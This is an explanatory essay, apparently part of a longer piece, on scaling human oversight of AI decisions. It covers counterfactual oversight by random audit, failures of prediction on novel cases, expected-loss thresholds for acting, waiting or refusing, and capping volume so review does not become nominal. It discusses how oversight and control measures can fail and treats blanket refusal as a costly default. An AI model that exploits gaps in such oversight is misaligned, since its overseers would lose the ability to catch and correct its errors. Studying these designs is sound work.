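In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed replacing most human decisions with predictions of them. Each time his system needs a person's judgement, it consults the person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Whether or not it consults them, it predicts what they would say if consulted and acts on the prediction.

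The system can't predict which cases will be randomly selected for checking, so it has to predict every answer as if somebody might check it. The checked cases also serve as an audit sample. Because the person's answer can arrive long after the system has acted, the person can spend hours on it. Checking 0.001% of Facebook's 60 billion monthly posts would have meant 600,000 consultations a month, and its 15,000 reviewers could have spent four hours on each.

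With a million decisions a month, the same rate gives only ten consultations. If the person agreed with all ten predictions, the true error rate could still be as high as 26%. The proposal therefore relies on a system that already understands people well and needs few examples. Christiano suggests that someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to dropping them, without seeing a box dropped. He accepts that weaker systems would have to consult people regularly.

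There is some evidence that people are predictable in narrow settings. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people's permission decisions were consistent within a domain and carried over to others, so the researchers used a few of each person's earlier decisions to predict later ones. Predicting what someone wants in a eulogy is harder, because most people have never commissioned one.

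The proposal relies on predictions staying accurate on new kinds of cases, and random consultation does little to test this. If a system makes a million decisions a month and 100 of them involve a new kind of case, randomly reviewing 0.001% of decisions would take about 83 years on average to reach the first one. Reviewing 0.1% would take ten months on average.

Yudkowsky (2015), another alignment researcher, illustrated the problem with ten barrels that a person can look into but the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The prediction is reasonable given what the AI has seen, but obviously wrong to the person. Christiano had argued that an AI that works well with human involvement could also work with very little of it, if the AI predicts people well enough. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but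 insisted that "well enough" must mean accurate, not just reasonable given past data. He expected predictions to fail at the most critical moments.

Lu and colleagues' system sends posts without close precedents to people, and a designer could add the same safeguard here. It would catch cases that look new, but it would miss the tenth barrel, which looks like the other nine from outside, and the eulogy for a family that wants the drinking mentioned, which looks like any other eulogy request. Judges also face cases that are visibly new, and according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), their values play a greater role in the decision when a case differs from precedent in an important way. A system that has learned only from earlier rulings has the least guidance in such cases.

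Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person has a one in a hundred chance of raising some vital objection in each round. They would almost certainly raise it within a thousand rounds. But silence is the most likely response in any single round, so a system that always predicts the most likely response would never raise the objection. The system could avoid this failure by acting on the probability of an objection instead, but it would then need a threshold for how high that probability must be before it stops.

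### What to do with a case nobody reviews

That threshold depends on what the system gives up by not acting. Suppose a wrong act loses L units and withholding the act loses w units, the value of the help that the person doesn't get. If the system's chance of error is p, acting has an expected loss of p × L. Acting and withholding are equally good when p × L = w, so

break-even error probability = w / L

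With w = 1 and L = 100, the system should act when its chance of error is below 1%. (If withholding loses nothing in cases where the act would have been wrong, the break-even is w/(w + L), or 0.99%.) At an error rate of 0.1%, acting loses 0.1 units per case on average and refusing loses 1. Over 999,000 unreviewed cases, an organisation that refuses them all loses 999,000 units, while one that lets the system act loses 99,900.

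A default action can be something other than acting or refusing. If nobody reviews the eulogy, the assistant could leave the drinking out on its own judgement. It could send two versions and let the daughter choose, which is easy to reverse. It could also ask her and wait, or decline to write about her father at all.

Suppose the reversible option loses 0.2 units because it is less convenient, and limits the loss from a mistake to 20. Waiting loses 0.5 units, and the missing information arrives 95% of the time. If it doesn't arrive, the system acts anyway. The expected losses per case are then:

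| Chance of error | Act | Reversible option | Wait | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 20% | 20 | 4.20 | 1.50 | 1 |

The best default is to act when the chance of error is below 0.25%, take the reversible option between 0.25% and 2%, wait between 2% and 10%, and refuse above 10%. Each threshold is the loss the more cautious option adds divided by the loss it prevents if there is an error. The first threshold, for example, is 0.2/80, or 0.25%.

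The reversible option is especially useful when nobody knows the error rate, as with most value questions. If the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, this option loses at most about 0.15 units more than the best choice, while acting could lose up to 2.35 more and refusing up to 0.9 more.

Refusing can be the worst mistake, although the table treats it as a small and certain loss. For a household applying for food aid, a refusal or an endless wait may do as much harm as any wrong act.

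Many organisations choose these defaults in a settings file. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for governing company AI agents that terminates or holds any action nobody approves in time, depending on the organisation's configuration. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design blocks any action without a valid approval on record. Blocking makes sense for the irreversible actions their design covers, but blocking routine actions with an error rate of 0.1% would cause the tenfold loss described above.

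Other systems act by default and reserve human review for cases where a mistake would do the most harm. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that looks for compromised accounts and decides routine cases itself. People label cases and evaluate the system, but they review live decisions only for a subset of managed accounts, where wrongly flagging a real business would do the most damage.

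### Making fewer decisions

An organisation can also reduce the number of cases until its reviewers can keep up. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes the case for this in fields such as patent examination and peer review, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions cheap. Proper review is possible only if

number of submissions × review time per submission ≤ reviewers' total time

If demand stays above this limit, some submissions go unread or reviewers spend less time on each. Review then becomes nominal, with people approving work they no longer really check. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got less time per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

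If demand grows by a constant percentage each year, hiring only delays the problem. At 30% growth, doubling a fixed staff delays it by 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% nearly doubles whatever time is left. Naito therefore proposes limiting how many submissions each verified person can make and capping the hours reviewers spend. People could exceed their limit by waiting in person for each extra submission, which they can't do in bulk.

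In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The simulations used assumed ranges rather than measured inputs. Most of the advantage disappeared if people learned to get around the scoring of submissions within about six years. The cap protects reviewers' time but doesn't shorten the queue. If demand keeps growing, the share of submissions that reviewers can accept shrinks toward zero.

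The main reply is that fewer decisions also mean fewer benefits. Naito argues that in high-loss fields the absolute number of serious failures is what matters, so a more accurate AI doesn't help if volume grows faster than accuracy. But with the losses above and an error rate of 0.1%, each decision is worth 0.9 units on average, so going from one million decisions to ten million adds 8.1 million units of net benefit along with 9,000 wrong acts. Counting only the failures would rule out that expansion and the past growth of many medical services.

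Making fewer decisions can still be better than reviewing cases in name only. The busy day described at the start has 10,000 decisions, 1,500 of them doubtful, and time for 300 reviews. Suppose the system errs on 20% of the doubtful cases and 0.1% of the others, and reviewers never err. If the system acts on everything they can't reach, the loss is 24,850 units. If reviewers rushed through all 1,500 doubtful cases and caught a fifth of the errors, the loss would be the same, but a person would be on record as having approved every case. If the system makes only 2,000 decisions that day, reviewers can see all 300 doubtful cases and the loss falls to 8,170 units, nearly all of it from the 8,000 decisions no longer made.

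Refusing only the 1,200 doubtful cases that nobody can review would lose just 2,050 units. A designer with a usable score should therefore withhold particular decisions instead of shrinking the whole service. Naito's proposal suits fields where no such score exists, or where a person has to read every submission whatever its score. Even in those fields, the limit has to apply to something people can do without. Naito concedes that a cap on submissions would be much harder to justify in lawsuits, because access to a court is a right.
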